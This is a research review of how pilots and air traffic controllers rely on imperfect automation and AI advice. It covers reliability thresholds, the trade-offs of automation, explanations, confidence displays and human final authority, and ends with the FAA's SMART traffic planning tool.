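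Rein and colleagues wanted a standard for judging the Conflict Probe, FAA software that predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. They kept nine of the 16 studies from the original analysis, added three, and used the size of each effect instead of a score based on statistical significance. They estimated that aids begin to help above 65% reliability, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability accounted for only 24% of the variation in how much the aids helped.

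The evidence that unreliable aids do harm was also thin. Only two of the 12 studies found negative effects, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. They found nine negative effects in all, none on the participants' main task. Without those two studies, there would have been no crossover point to estimate.

Aids with similar reliability had very different effects on different tasks. An aid that was right 67% of the time greatly improved performance in an artificial visual search, but people operating simulated unmanned aircraft did worse with aids that were right 64% of the time. In a 2010 experiment by Rovira and Parasuraman, certified air traffic controllers gained almost nothing from an aid that was right 67% of the time and a moderate amount from one that was right 75%. That fits a reliability threshold of around 70%, but it is a single experiment.

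A single threshold is unlikely to hold for every task. Following an aid that is right 70% of the time could help someone who is right 60% of the time alone, but it would make someone who is right 90% of the time less accurate. In a task with two equally likely answers, even an aid that is right 60% of the time carries some information, so a person who used it perfectly would be at least as accurate with it as without it. If such an aid does harm, people must be giving it too much weight or spending attention on it that they need elsewhere. This may be why Macnamara and colleagues say that the 70% figure applies "at least in high workload conditions".

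A warning system's measured reliability also depends on how researchers count the times it correctly stays silent. Engineers tested the Conflict Probe on pairs of aircraft that came fairly near each other, within 25 nautical miles horizontally and 4,000 feet vertically in one analysis. The probe's reliability was above Rein and colleagues' confidence interval when they counted every correct silence as a success, and below it when they counted none. Whether the software passes therefore depends on how many easy cases are included.

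The accuracy of the invented warning system, with its 99% hit rate and 1% false alarm rate, is also ambiguous. The system is right in 99% of all situations, but if we leave out those where it was correctly silent, it is right in only 9% of the rest. A controller cannot judge from either figure alone whether the alerts are worth having. Rein and colleagues concluded that a usable standard would need advice from working controllers about which encounters matter. They also suggested reporting the share of alerts that are true, although they found no reliable link between that share and the benefit of an aid.

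### Controllers with an imperfect conflict aid

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed arrangement in which pilots and controllers would share responsibility for decisions. When a conflict detection aid worked reliably, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload than when they worked without it. When the aid was imperfect, they were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

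The controllers could have found that conflict without help, so when the aid failed, they did worse than they would have done without it. But this doesn't show that they would be safer without the aid overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controllers working by hand detect 90% of conflicts. With an aid, they detect 98% of the conflicts it flags and 50% of those it misses. If the aid misses 2% of conflicts, the results for 1,000 conflicts would be as follows.

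| | Missed by hand | Missed with the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 980 conflicts that the aid flags | 98 | about 20 |
| 20 conflicts that the aid misses | 2 | 10 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | about 30 |

The aid causes eight misses and prevents about 78. It would have to miss about one conflict in six before the controllers did as badly with it as without it. The net benefit would be smaller if the conflicts it missed were the most dangerous ones.

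### Reliability and difficulty

Zhang and colleagues studied how an aid's reliability and a task's difficulty combine. Thirty-six students judged as quickly as possible whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. In separate sessions they worked without help, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, and with one that was right 50% of the time. They learned after each trial whether they had been correct.

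The better aid made little difference. Students using it were about one percentage point more accurate on hard shapes than without help and slightly less accurate on easy ones, but neither difference was statistically reliable. They were also no faster. The 50% aid was no better than a coin toss, so students would have done best to ignore it, but they answered more slowly with it than with no aid.

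In a second experiment, again with 36 students, the aids changed at random from trial to trial. This time the better aid clearly improved accuracy on hard shapes, but not on easy ones. Students answered fastest with no aid. Advice can help more when people often get the answer wrong alone, but reading and weighing it takes time even when it doesn't help.

The first experiment probably understates the harm from wrong advice. Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who were right less than half the time when the better aid gave a wrong answer on a hard shape, because they took this as a sign of inattention. But these may have been the students who relied on the aid most. The delays were mostly tens of milliseconds, too small to matter to a pilot, although advice about a route or a conflict takes much longer to consider than a one-word label above a shape.

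### Better routine performance, worse performance after failure

Aids also differ in how much of the task they do. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more at a given stage, or if it also takes over a later stage, for example by recommending a turn as well as pointing out the conflict. The researchers found that more automation helps while it works but leaves people worse off when it fails, as Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

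Few of the papers reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by each measure, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 would mean that a measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 would mean that it fell with every increase.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
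| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The result for workload fell just short of statistical significance, and in two of the 12 experiments workload rose strongly with more automation. The correlations show only how consistently a measure rose or fell, not by how much, so the larger figure for routine performance does not mean that the benefits outweigh the losses.

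The trade-off was strongest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and recommend keeping them involved in those choices wherever taking over manually is a serious concern.

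The −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, both by the same Berlin group, because the others did not measure performance after a breakdown. This limits its value as a guide for designers of conflict tools. In one experiment, Manzey and colleagues compared three aids with manual control. People did better on both their main task and a second task with the aids, but after the automation broke down, those who had received more help tended to do worse.

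The figure of −0.34 comes from comparisons in which the automation stopped and people had to do the work themselves, as a controller would if the conflict tool's screen went blank. It does not measure how well people catch bad recommendations, such as a bad turn, which come with no such signal. Onnasch and colleagues did include people who followed wrong advice, but counted this as a sign of poor situation awareness.

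### The dispute over the lumberjack effect

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning argued that such data were a poor basis for designing complex workplaces, and questioned why design guidance relied on a model with doubtful predictive value.

Jamieson and Skraaning then looked for the trade-off among professional operators in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). The operators worked in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, either by hand or with one of three versions of a computerised procedure system. More automation did not make them significantly worse at handling failures, and by the study's measure their situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers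 of complex systems.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues gave five reasons for thinking that the study had not tested the model properly:

- The failure was in a valve in the plant, while the procedure system kept working. The model predicts what happens when the automation itself fails.
- The awareness measure asked operators which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
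- Operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
- With eight crews in each condition, the study could have overlooked a real effect.
- It did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the gains with the losses.

The objection about the valve is the most damaging. An assistant that still works when something else goes wrong ought to help, and more assistance may help more. In aviation, a working conflict tool helps the controller recover when a pilot misses a turn, but relying on the tool makes recovery harder when it fails to detect an aircraft. The nuclear study provides useful evidence about the first situation but little about the second.

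But a flawed test is not evidence for the model either. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis had little data from professionals in realistic settings, and that it is still unclear whether the effect occurs in complex workplaces. Three of the 18 experiments used experts. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that the trade-off was different for them, but three experiments were unlikely to reveal a modest difference.

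A later air traffic simulation with 192 participants suggests a way to reduce the trade-off. One form of automation highlighted conflicts and near misses, and a more advanced form resolved the conflicts itself but failed once. Participants who still had reliable highlighting noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had only the advanced form, and fewer of them missed it. They could compare the resolution with the highlighting. This would not help if both forms used the same data and overlooked the same aircraft.

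Short experiments may also underestimate how badly people cope after a failure, because they end before skills have time to fade. Macnamara and colleagues expect frequent use of AI assistants to erode skill more than older automation does, because AI takes over more of the thinking. They add that people may not notice the loss, because they are still doing the job and getting good results. When they wrote, they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect users' skills, so they based this prediction on studies of older automation.

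### The cost of checking everything

Telling people to check every recommendation might reduce what they miss when they rely on automation, but checking takes time, and a controller's time is limited.

Suppose a conflict tool makes 60 suggestions an hour. The controller needs 30 seconds to solve a conflict by hand, 20 seconds to check a suggestion thoroughly, and 3 seconds to accept one without checking. As in an earlier example, the tool is right in 95% of cases when both aircraft are level and in 60% when one is climbing, and both aircraft are level in four-fifths of cases. A thorough check catches any error, and the controller then solves the conflict by hand.

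| What the controller does | Minutes per hour | Wrong suggestions accepted per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solves everything by hand | 30 | None |
| Accepts everything | 3 | 7.2 |
| Checks everything | 23.6 | None |
| Checks only when an aircraft is climbing | 8.8 | 2.4 |

The tool saves 27 minutes an hour if the controller accepts everything, but only about six if the controller checks everything. Checking everything saves time only if a check takes less than r times as long as solving the problem by hand. Here the limit is about 26 seconds per check.

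Close supervision may therefore cancel the benefit that people hope to get from automation. Ranes and colleagues suggested this as the reason army aviators who used automation more did not report less workload. Real checks are also imperfect. A controller who checks a very reliable tool will sometimes reject good suggestions, and as in the 99% example, this can reduce accuracy more than catching the tool's errors improves it.

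If the controller's other duties take 45 minutes of the hour, only 15 remain. Checking everything would take nearly 24, so the controller would have to skip some checks, probably whichever were easiest to skip, or neglect other aircraft. If the procedure required every check, an investigator could later find that the controller had broken it, although nobody could have followed it in that traffic.

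The controller can easily check all the suggestions about climbing aircraft within the 15 minutes. Checking only these covers a fifth of the suggestions but catches two-thirds of the errors, because the tool is weakest there. That leaves about six minutes for spot checks on the rest, which could also show whether the tool has got worse at handling level flight. Some wrong suggestions would still get through. If even a few an hour are too many, the controller needs a better tool or less traffic, because there isn't time to check every suggestion.

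## Experiments with AI advice and explanations

Most research on complacency, automation bias and mistrust has used autopilots, alarms and simple laboratory aids. Some of these findings may not hold for AI advice, which can differ from older automation in ways that affect reliance. An AI system's errors can be hard to predict, its advice can be much better in some situations than in others, and a software update can change its behaviour. It can also give a fluent explanation for whatever it recommends.

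### Errors, uneven competence and updates

Researchers who want to study unpredictable errors need a system that has learned from data and makes its own mistakes. Ventura and colleagues used one in their study of skin lesions. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and which set they saw explained much more of the variation in their calibration than what the researchers had told them about the system. Two controllers using the same learned tool might likewise form different views of it in their first week, even if neither is careless.

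Many experiments on AI advice generate the advice with a simple formula or a script instead of a learned model. These experiments can test how people treat advice when they cannot see how it was produced, but not whether people can anticipate the odd mistakes of a learned system.

Researchers can still script an aid to perform better on some problems than on others. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), psychology students steered a ship on a screen to avoid colliding with another. They had eight seconds to choose whether to turn left, turn right or stay on course, and an aid recommended one of the three. In an experiment with 56 students, the researchers made the aid worse on harder problems, where turning left and turning right were almost equally safe.

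| Problem | Turn recommendations that were right | Turn recommendations that students followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 9 of 9 (100%) | 80.6% |
| Medium | 8 of 11 (73%) | 73.4% |
| Hard | 7 of 12 (58%) | 64.3% |

The students accepted fewer recommendations on hard problems than on easy ones, but their acceptance rate fell by only 16 percentage points while the aid's accuracy fell by 42. They also rejected about a fifth of the recommendations on easy problems, where the aid was always right. They could learn from a score after every trial, and the ships' paths gave some indication of how hard a problem was. There may be no such visible sign of which problems a learned model tends to get wrong.

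Evidence on updates is indirect, because experiments like these keep the software the same throughout. Fox and Boehm-Davis found that people kept mistrusting a system after it improved, which suggests that an update that fixes a poor tool will not immediately regain its users' trust.

### Pilots choosing a diversion airport

An assistant can name an airport, or it can help pilots keep track of their options and leave the choice to them. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, compared these approaches with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, who had a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each pilot flew a simulator alone, with a tablet that listed nearby airports and their weather, runways, distance and fuel on arrival. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

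- The basic version showed the list and a map once an emergency had begun.
- The recommendation version also ranked the airports, recommended up to three, and marked in yellow or red any conditions that an airport barely met or failed to meet.
- Continuous support showed the list and coloured marks during normal flight as well, but never recommended an airport.
- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

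The recommendations came from a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, not from a learned model. Even so, the formula weighed so many criteria that pilots would have struggled to work out why it ranked one airport above another.

One scenario tested whether pilots would follow a poor recommendation. Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing, and the AI recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, without considering the many other flights that would also be heading there. The researchers had discussed the scenario beforehand with four other pilots, who raised the traffic problem without prompting. The researchers had also told participants that the AI considered only what was in the table, which did not include traffic.

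| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The remaining three pilots preferred Berlin for other reasons, such as its being closer.

The difference between the basic and recommendation versions was statistically significant (p = 0.02), though correcting for testing three versions against the basic one would raise the p-value to about 0.06. The differences between the three AI versions could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that software that names an airport can stop pilots from thinking about what it leaves out, but only weak evidence that continuous support prevents this.

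Continuous support could also bias pilots' choices, even without recommending anything. The software marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and many of the pilots who saw the mark found it hard to ignore, even though they considered the runway safe. Pilots with the basic version dismissed the wet runway or did not mention it.

In the other two scenarios, nearly all the pilots chose the airport that the software ranked first. After an engine failure, 30 of the 32 chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, and when a passenger had a heart attack, 31 chose Casablanca. But seven of the eight pilots with the basic version, which made no recommendations, also chose Casablanca, so the high agreement in that scenario is not evidence that pilots relied on the software's advice.

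Zhang and colleagues expected recommendations to produce the fastest decisions. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds sooner on average than those with the basic version, pilots with continuous support 99 seconds sooner, and pilots with both 119 seconds sooner. The 85-second difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the AI versions did not differ reliably from each other. In the heart attack scenario, pilots with both decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, but this difference also fell just short of significance. When Hamburg closed and there was no hurry, pilots took about the same time with every version.

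Recommendations alone may have saved less time than expected because pilots had to verify them. Pilots with continuous support could prepare before the emergency, when the researchers were not yet timing them. This would help in service, since crews have plenty of time to prepare on a quiet flight, but the pilots in the experiment did not necessarily do less work in total.

In interviews, 30 of the pilots said the main benefit was seeing a lot of information quickly. Seventeen wanted to know what the figures included, such as whether the fuel on arrival counted the final reserve, while only three asked why the system had recommended a particular airport. Some suggested the system should wait to give its recommendation until they had made their own choice. One pilot compared this to a captain who avoids stating a preference before hearing the first officer's. In experiments reviewed by Zhang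 and colleagues, this order reduced overreliance, but people liked the system less.

### MAHALO's personalised advice

The MUFASA project found that controllers accept advice more often when it matches their own earlier solutions. A later European project, MAHALO, tried to achieve this match with machine learning. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe trials with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data.

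The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that did the routine work and recommended a turn whenever two aircraft were in conflict. Personal advice imitated the controller's own solutions, and group advice imitated those of the controllers as a whole. "Optimal" advice came from a system that learned to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible, without taking the controllers' preferences into account. Each kind of advice was shown at three levels of detail. The first was a line showing the new heading, the second added a diagram of the headings that would cause a conflict, and the third also added a text giving the distance the advice was meant to keep between the aircraft.

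Matching the advice to the controller had inconsistent effects. Controllers agreed least with the group advice in one Swedish scenario and least with the optimal advice in the other. In one of the Italian scenarios, they agreed most with the optimal advice and even rated it as more like their own solutions than the personal advice was.

The personal advice evidently did not match those controllers' preferences. The researchers had too little data to train a stable model of each person, so they built the advice from patterns in that controller's solutions. But most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, which way, and how much distance they left. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, which fits the Swedish results better than the Italian ones.

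The optimal advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came early and aimed to keep aircraft about seven nautical miles apart. In Sweden it came more than a minute later and aimed for about ten and a half. Both distances are above the usual minimum of five. The Italian controllers liked their version better in one scenario, while the Swedish controllers disliked theirs in one. The controllers and part of the interface differed too, among other things. Still, the results suggest that an update that changes a setting or two could make controllers dislike a tool they had liked, even if its advice stayed safe.

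The researchers expected controllers to respond better to advice that came with more information. The extra information had no overall effect, and the trend was in the opposite direction. One likely reason is that it showed controllers how much the advice differed from what they would have done. When the optimal advice aimed for a distance close to a controller's own preference, more information left the response unchanged or improved it. Controllers who preferred a different distance generally responded less well and changed the advice more.

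The information may therefore have helped controllers judge the advice, even though it did not make them accept more of it. MAHALO cannot show whether they judged it well, because the project was not designed to test wrong advice. The Italian controllers could modify a recommendation but not reject it outright.

### Explanations that controllers have time to use

An explanation can also reduce trust by exposing a fault. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers thought aloud while watching two of Project Bluebird's agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules, while Falcon works out the best combination of plans for a group of aircraft. The display marked the aircraft each agent was taking into account and also showed Falcon's plans.

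The marks helped controllers to find mistakes. For example, Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because a faster one was catching up with it, but a controller called the 12-knot difference in speed "basically nothing". Falcon's display gave controllers more information, but they found it harder to interpret. One controller described becoming more and more negative as an agent repeatedly failed to plan early enough for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues concluded that transparency lets controllers decide whether to trust an agent but does not guarantee that they will trust it. These findings are preliminary and based on observation, and the study did not count how often the controllers' criticisms were right.

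The controllers in that study were observing and had no traffic of their own to manage. According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), a step-by-step replay of an agent's decisions is useful for training and validation but would be an unnecessary burden in routine work.

HAIKU's assistant for tower controllers at Alicante airport in Spain suggests an order for aircraft to land and take off, and sorts its explanations by reading time. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels of explanation. A traffic overview takes less than five seconds to read, and a brief reason for a change of order takes less than ten seconds. The data behind the change take up to a minute, and a log for review after the shift takes up to five minutes.

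The standard explanation gives only the time at which an aircraft should use the runway. For arrivals, this depends on a learned model's estimate of the landing time, which controllers can quickly compare with their own estimate. This lets them check one important input, but it would not reveal a mistake in how the software ordered the aircraft.

Venditti and colleagues had tested the design only in early sessions with simple prototypes. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, on the European Commission's research database CORDIS, describes a first round of tests of all six HAIKU assistants by February 2024, but gives no figures for how well people performed with them. One of the six is meant to help pilots startled by an unexpected event. In *FOCUS*, five pilots tried an assistant of this kind in an A320 simulator and welcomed it. In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, six pilots evaluated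 three types of rerouting help through walkthroughs and questionnaires.

CODA, another project, predicts controllers' mental state and adapts the automation to it. UPM, a university in Madrid, reports improvements in workload, stress and fatigue in its trials. These measures are useful, but a controller who is relaxed and likes the software can still accept a bad instruction.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

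People who can see why a system recommends something should find it easier to notice when the system is wrong. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) tested this online with 126 people in the United States. Each participant moved a ship around a screen with six others, one of which was hostile and either approached the participant's ship or copied its movements. Participants had to identify the hostile ship and its behaviour from how it responded to their moves.

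Without help, people get about half of these problems right. From the sixth move onwards, an aid highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile. The aid was right 87% of the time, and participants who had it were right 75% of the time. Half of them also saw an explanation, for example, that ship 2 had shadowed them for 13 of the last 15 moves.

Pharmer and colleagues tested a different kind of transparency. With each recommendation, half of their 56 students saw the aid's confidence rating, as a percentage, that the manoeuvre was the best one. The results of the two experiments can be compared. The figure for acceptance of correct advice in the hostile ship task was calculated from the other figures.

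| | Hostile ship, no explanation | Hostile ship, explanation | Collision avoidance, no confidence figure | Collision avoidance, confidence figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated trust | 5.03 out of 7 | 5.49 out of 7 | 8.10 out of 10 | 7.24 out of 10 |
| Accepted right advice | about 89% | about 90% | 74.5% | 76.2% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 68% | 74% | 51.3% | 60.6% |
| Difference between the two | 21 points | 16 points | 23 points | 16 points |

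The explanation reliably raised trust but had no other reliable effect. In the hostile ship task, participants accepted advice 88% of the time overall with an explanation and 86% without one. They accepted wrong advice 71% of the time on average, and slightly more often with an explanation. The confidence figure had no reliable effect on trust or acceptance.

In both experiments, participants were slightly worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice when they had the added information, but this could be due to chance. Based on the published statistics, the 95% range for the effect on acceptance of wrong advice is about 8 points lower to 20 points higher for the explanation, and about 8 points lower to 26 points higher for the confidence figure. Neither experiment rules out a small benefit or a substantial harm, but a large benefit is unlikely in these tasks.

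Participants paid some attention to the explanation. When it first appeared, they took 2.3 seconds before their next move, compared with 1.7 seconds for the previous move. Patton and colleagues suggest that the task left participants too little mental capacity to use the explanation, or that the explanation lacked the information they needed.

The second possibility is plausible because the explanation described only the highlighted ship, so participants could not see whether another ship had behaved almost as suspiciously. If two ships tied, the aid picked one at random and gave the same kind of explanation as when one ship was clearly the most suspicious. The statement about the ship's movements would be true whether the advice was right or wrong, so it did little to help participants tell right advice from wrong. Including the count for the next most suspicious ship would have shown them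 how close the decision was.

An explanation given before the task may have worked better. In another experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, 72 students learned at the start that the aid took into account the rule of passing behind the other ship, which an earlier version had ignored. Students followed 72% of correct turn recommendations, up from 66% in the earlier study, and 68% of wrong ones, down from 85%. They still accepted correct advice only four percentage points more often than wrong advice. The apparent improvement may not have come from the explanation, because the aid and the scoring had also changed.

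Other research is more favourable. Pharmer and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, in which transparency improved the accuracy of people working with automation. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which explanations reduced overreliance under certain conditions, but they also cite studies in which explanations increased it, even among experts. An explanation probably helps most when it gives the person something easier to check than the whole problem is to solve. The expected runway time at Alicante does this, but the hostile ship explanation mostly did not.

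The ship and Alicante systems also gave very simple explanations, using fixed phrases that software filled in with its own data. A language model can write a fuller and more persuasive justification, even for a wrong answer, and that justification may not reflect how the system reached its recommendation. Results from fixed phrases could therefore understate how much a fluent explanation can mislead.

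### When a confidence figure helps

A confidence figure can be more useful than an explanation because it can be lower when the advice is more likely to be wrong. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter tested a display that showed pilots a decision aid's current confidence while they dealt with in-flight icing. Zhang and colleagues list this among several experiments in which confidence displays improved people's reliance. They add that the figures have to match the system's real accuracy, which is difficult because models can report high confidence when they are wrong.

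The percentages the aid displayed in the collision avoidance task did not match its accuracy well. It displayed 75% to 80% on easy problems, where it was always right, and 65% to 69% on hard ones, where it was right 58% of the time. The average displayed was about 72%, close to the aid's average accuracy of 75%, but the display varied by only 15 points while accuracy varied by 42. In Lee and See's terms, the display had good overall calibration but poor resolution. It also never fell below 65%, so a student who believed it would still have followed the aid unless they expected to do better than the displayed percentage on their own.

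The hypothetical conflict tool from earlier illustrates how much this matters. It is right 95% of the time when both aircraft are level, which is four-fifths of cases, and 60% of the time when one is climbing. Suppose a controller working alone is right 80% of the time in either situation, and always relies on either the tool or their own judgment, whichever seems more accurate.

| Confidence shown for level flight | Confidence shown for a climb | What the controller does | Right overall |
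| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 88% | 88% | Always follows the tool | 88% |
| 95% | 60% | Follows it for level flight only | 92% |
| 90% | 85% | Always follows the tool | 88% |
| 70% | 95% | Follows it for climbs only | 76% |

Accurate figures raise the controller's success rate by four points. Figures of 90% and 85% are nearly right on average, but they bring no improvement because both are above the controller's own 80%. The figures in the last row are too low for level flight and too high for climbs, and the controller would do much better without them.

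Even accurate confidence figures can be useless. If the controller alone were right only 50% of the time, the tool would be the better choice in both situations, and knowing its confidence would not change the decision. A confidence figure also has little value to a crew with five seconds to respond to a collision warning, because they have no time to work out an alternative.

A learned model may also give a high confidence figure for a case unlike anything in its training data. Ventura and colleagues displayed a separate reliability score, which measured how well each photograph fitted the data the model had learned from. In one example, the model gave a melanoma score of 98 out of 100, but the reliability score was only 11. A conflict tool could use a similar score to show a controller when the traffic is unlike anything in its training data. The controller would also need to know how to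 respond to a low score.

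## Whether a human's final say protects against wrong advice

Developers and officials often defend AI advice by saying that a person can reject it. Phillip Buckendorf runs Air Space Intelligence, the company behind SMART, a traffic planning tool that the FAA introduced in September 2026. He told NPR that the AI "does the math" and that the people who receive its recommendations "are the decider, they are the judge" (Ortutay and Funk, 2026, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*). The US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, similarly called AI a tool that would not replace humans in managing the airspace (CBS News, *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*).

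The reasoning is that wrong advice does no harm until someone acts on it, so a person who can reject it protects everyone else. That works only under certain conditions:

- The person notices that there is a decision to make.
- They can tell wrong advice from right in the time they have.
- They are free to reject it.
- They do in fact reject wrong advice more often than right advice.

Protection can be weak even when a reviewer usually notices that a decision is needed, recognises wrong advice and feels able to reject it. Suppose a reviewer notices 90% of the times a wrong recommendation calls for a decision, recognises the error in 70% of those, and feels able to reject the advice in 80% of the cases they recognise. They will stop 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%, of wrong recommendations. Giving them complete freedom to reject advice would raise this only to 63%.

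### Noticing that there is a decision to make

Pilots and controllers can reject only the advice a system gives. If a conflict tool fails to detect two converging aircraft, the controller has no recommendation to reject. Skitka's students missed far more of the events that the aid did not announce when they had the aid than when they worked without it. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, the autothrottle closed the throttles without requiring anyone's approval, so the crew had to notice the loss of speed themselves.

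A controller's final say can protect against wrong advice while the controller is still looking for conflicts independently. US controllers who acted on a conflict had usually done so before the alert sounded. This protection weakens as software takes over the search, because controllers then have less reason to look at traffic that the software has not flagged.

### Recognising bad advice in time

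Pilots who get a collision warning have no time to check it, and pilots with more time may not check the advice they get either. Most of the pilots who were advised to divert to Hanover never considered the traffic there, although they were in no hurry. In the experiments described earlier, explanations and confidence figures did not reliably help people reject wrong advice.

Professionals often know things the software does not, which is the best reason to think their final say protects against wrong advice. Some pilots rejected Hanover because of traffic, and US controllers who left conflict alerts unanswered do not seem to have ignored the true ones.

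How well a human's final say protects against wrong advice depends on whether the reviewer has separate evidence. A controller who can see that an aircraft is about to turn away has a reason to dismiss an alert. A reviewer who has only the software's forecast and the recommendation based on it can check whether the recommendation follows from the forecast, but not whether the forecast is wrong.

### Freedom to say no

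Rules sometimes deliberately remove the human's final say, as when they require pilots to follow a collision-avoidance advisory. Workload can also remove it in practice, because a controller who receives more suggestions than they have time to check may reject any of them but has little chance of judging well which ones to reject.

Fear of blame may also discourage managers from rejecting advice. If delays build up after a manager rejects a recommendation, the manager has to justify that decision, while one who accepted it can point to the software. If managers are judged mainly on delays, accepting is safer for them even when the advice looks doubtful. An organisation that blames whoever approved a bad plan may instead discourage managers from accepting advice.

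International rules give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft, and even the collision-avoidance rule makes an exception when obeying would endanger the aircraft. Legal authority is useful because it settles who may act when sources disagree, which was unclear to the crews near Überlingen, but it does not give the pilot time to act.

### Rejecting more wrong advice than right

The students in the collision-avoidance experiment by Pharmer and colleagues met this condition, but at least half of the wrong advice still got through.

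Even someone who rejects wrong advice much more often than right advice can make decisions worse if the tool is very reliable, as the earlier override example showed. How bad a wrong acceptance has to be, compared with a wrong rejection, for overriding to be worthwhile is

r(1 − A) ÷ ((1 − r)(1 − B)),

where r is again the chance that the advice is right, and A and B are the rates at which the person accepts right and wrong advice. For a controller who rejects 5% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, the ratio is about 8 when the tool is right 99% of the time. If the tool improves to 99.9%, the ratio rises to about 83.

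The strongest defence of the final say is that this ratio is often easy to exceed, because following a bad turn can do much more harm than rejecting a good one. Without the right to reject advice, all wrong advice would take effect, and the system's designers would have to anticipate every sick passenger and closed runway. The defence works best in tasks such as traffic planning, where rejecting good advice does little harm and a person has time to think.

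### What SMART does

The FAA's pre-launch fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes a planning system that works alongside the agency's existing systems. SMART uses AI to analyse airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints, predicts traffic flow, and recommends routes and departure times. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

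SMART is meant to spot places where there will be more flights than the airspace can take, and to move some of those flights before the congestion starts. It does not tell a controller to turn one aircraft away from another. Frank Matus of Thales, which Bloomberg named as a competitor for the contract, told FLYING that the project was "not about the safety-critical air traffic management function" that controllers perform.

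The FAA now closes airspace affected by weather in large rectangular blocks, according to a government fact sheet that Ortutay and Funk describe. Storms are irregularly shaped and may have gaps that aircraft could safely fly through. A better forecast of how those gaps will move would let planners keep more of the airspace open.

The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 for flights at the three main airports around Washington. On 10 November it extended the tool to the airspace of all 22 en route centres (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). The work is part of a 12-year, $875 million contract with Air Space Intelligence. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, told the Associated Press that no other country had a working tool like it, although EUROCONTROL was testing one.

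### Three sets of reviewers

FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's data and send recommendations to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, the command centre passes them to the facilities that handle the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to use them. Ortutay and Funk differ slightly on the last step, writing that the command centre relays the advice to controllers to consider. If Ryan and Pope are right, the controllers who separate the aircraft may not be able to decline the recommendations themselves.

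Having several reviewers helps only if they catch different errors. In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 recommendations are right and 50 are wrong, and any one reviewer who really checks them stops half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones.

| Reviewers | Wrong recommendations that get through | Right recommendations stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 25 | about 48 |
| Three who check independently | about 6 | about 136 |
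| Three, of whom the second and third accept whatever the first approved | 25 | about 48 |

Three independent checks stop most of the bad advice, but they also block more of the good advice. The later reviewers add nothing if they assume that the specialists in Washington have already checked it. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone.

SMART's reviewers probably have some knowledge of their own. A local manager may know that a controller has gone home ill or that a storm is behaving differently from the forecast. However, the FAA says the tool is meant to give everyone a single shared picture of schedules, weather and airspace. This makes it easier to agree on a plan, but an error in the picture will mislead all the reviewers at once.

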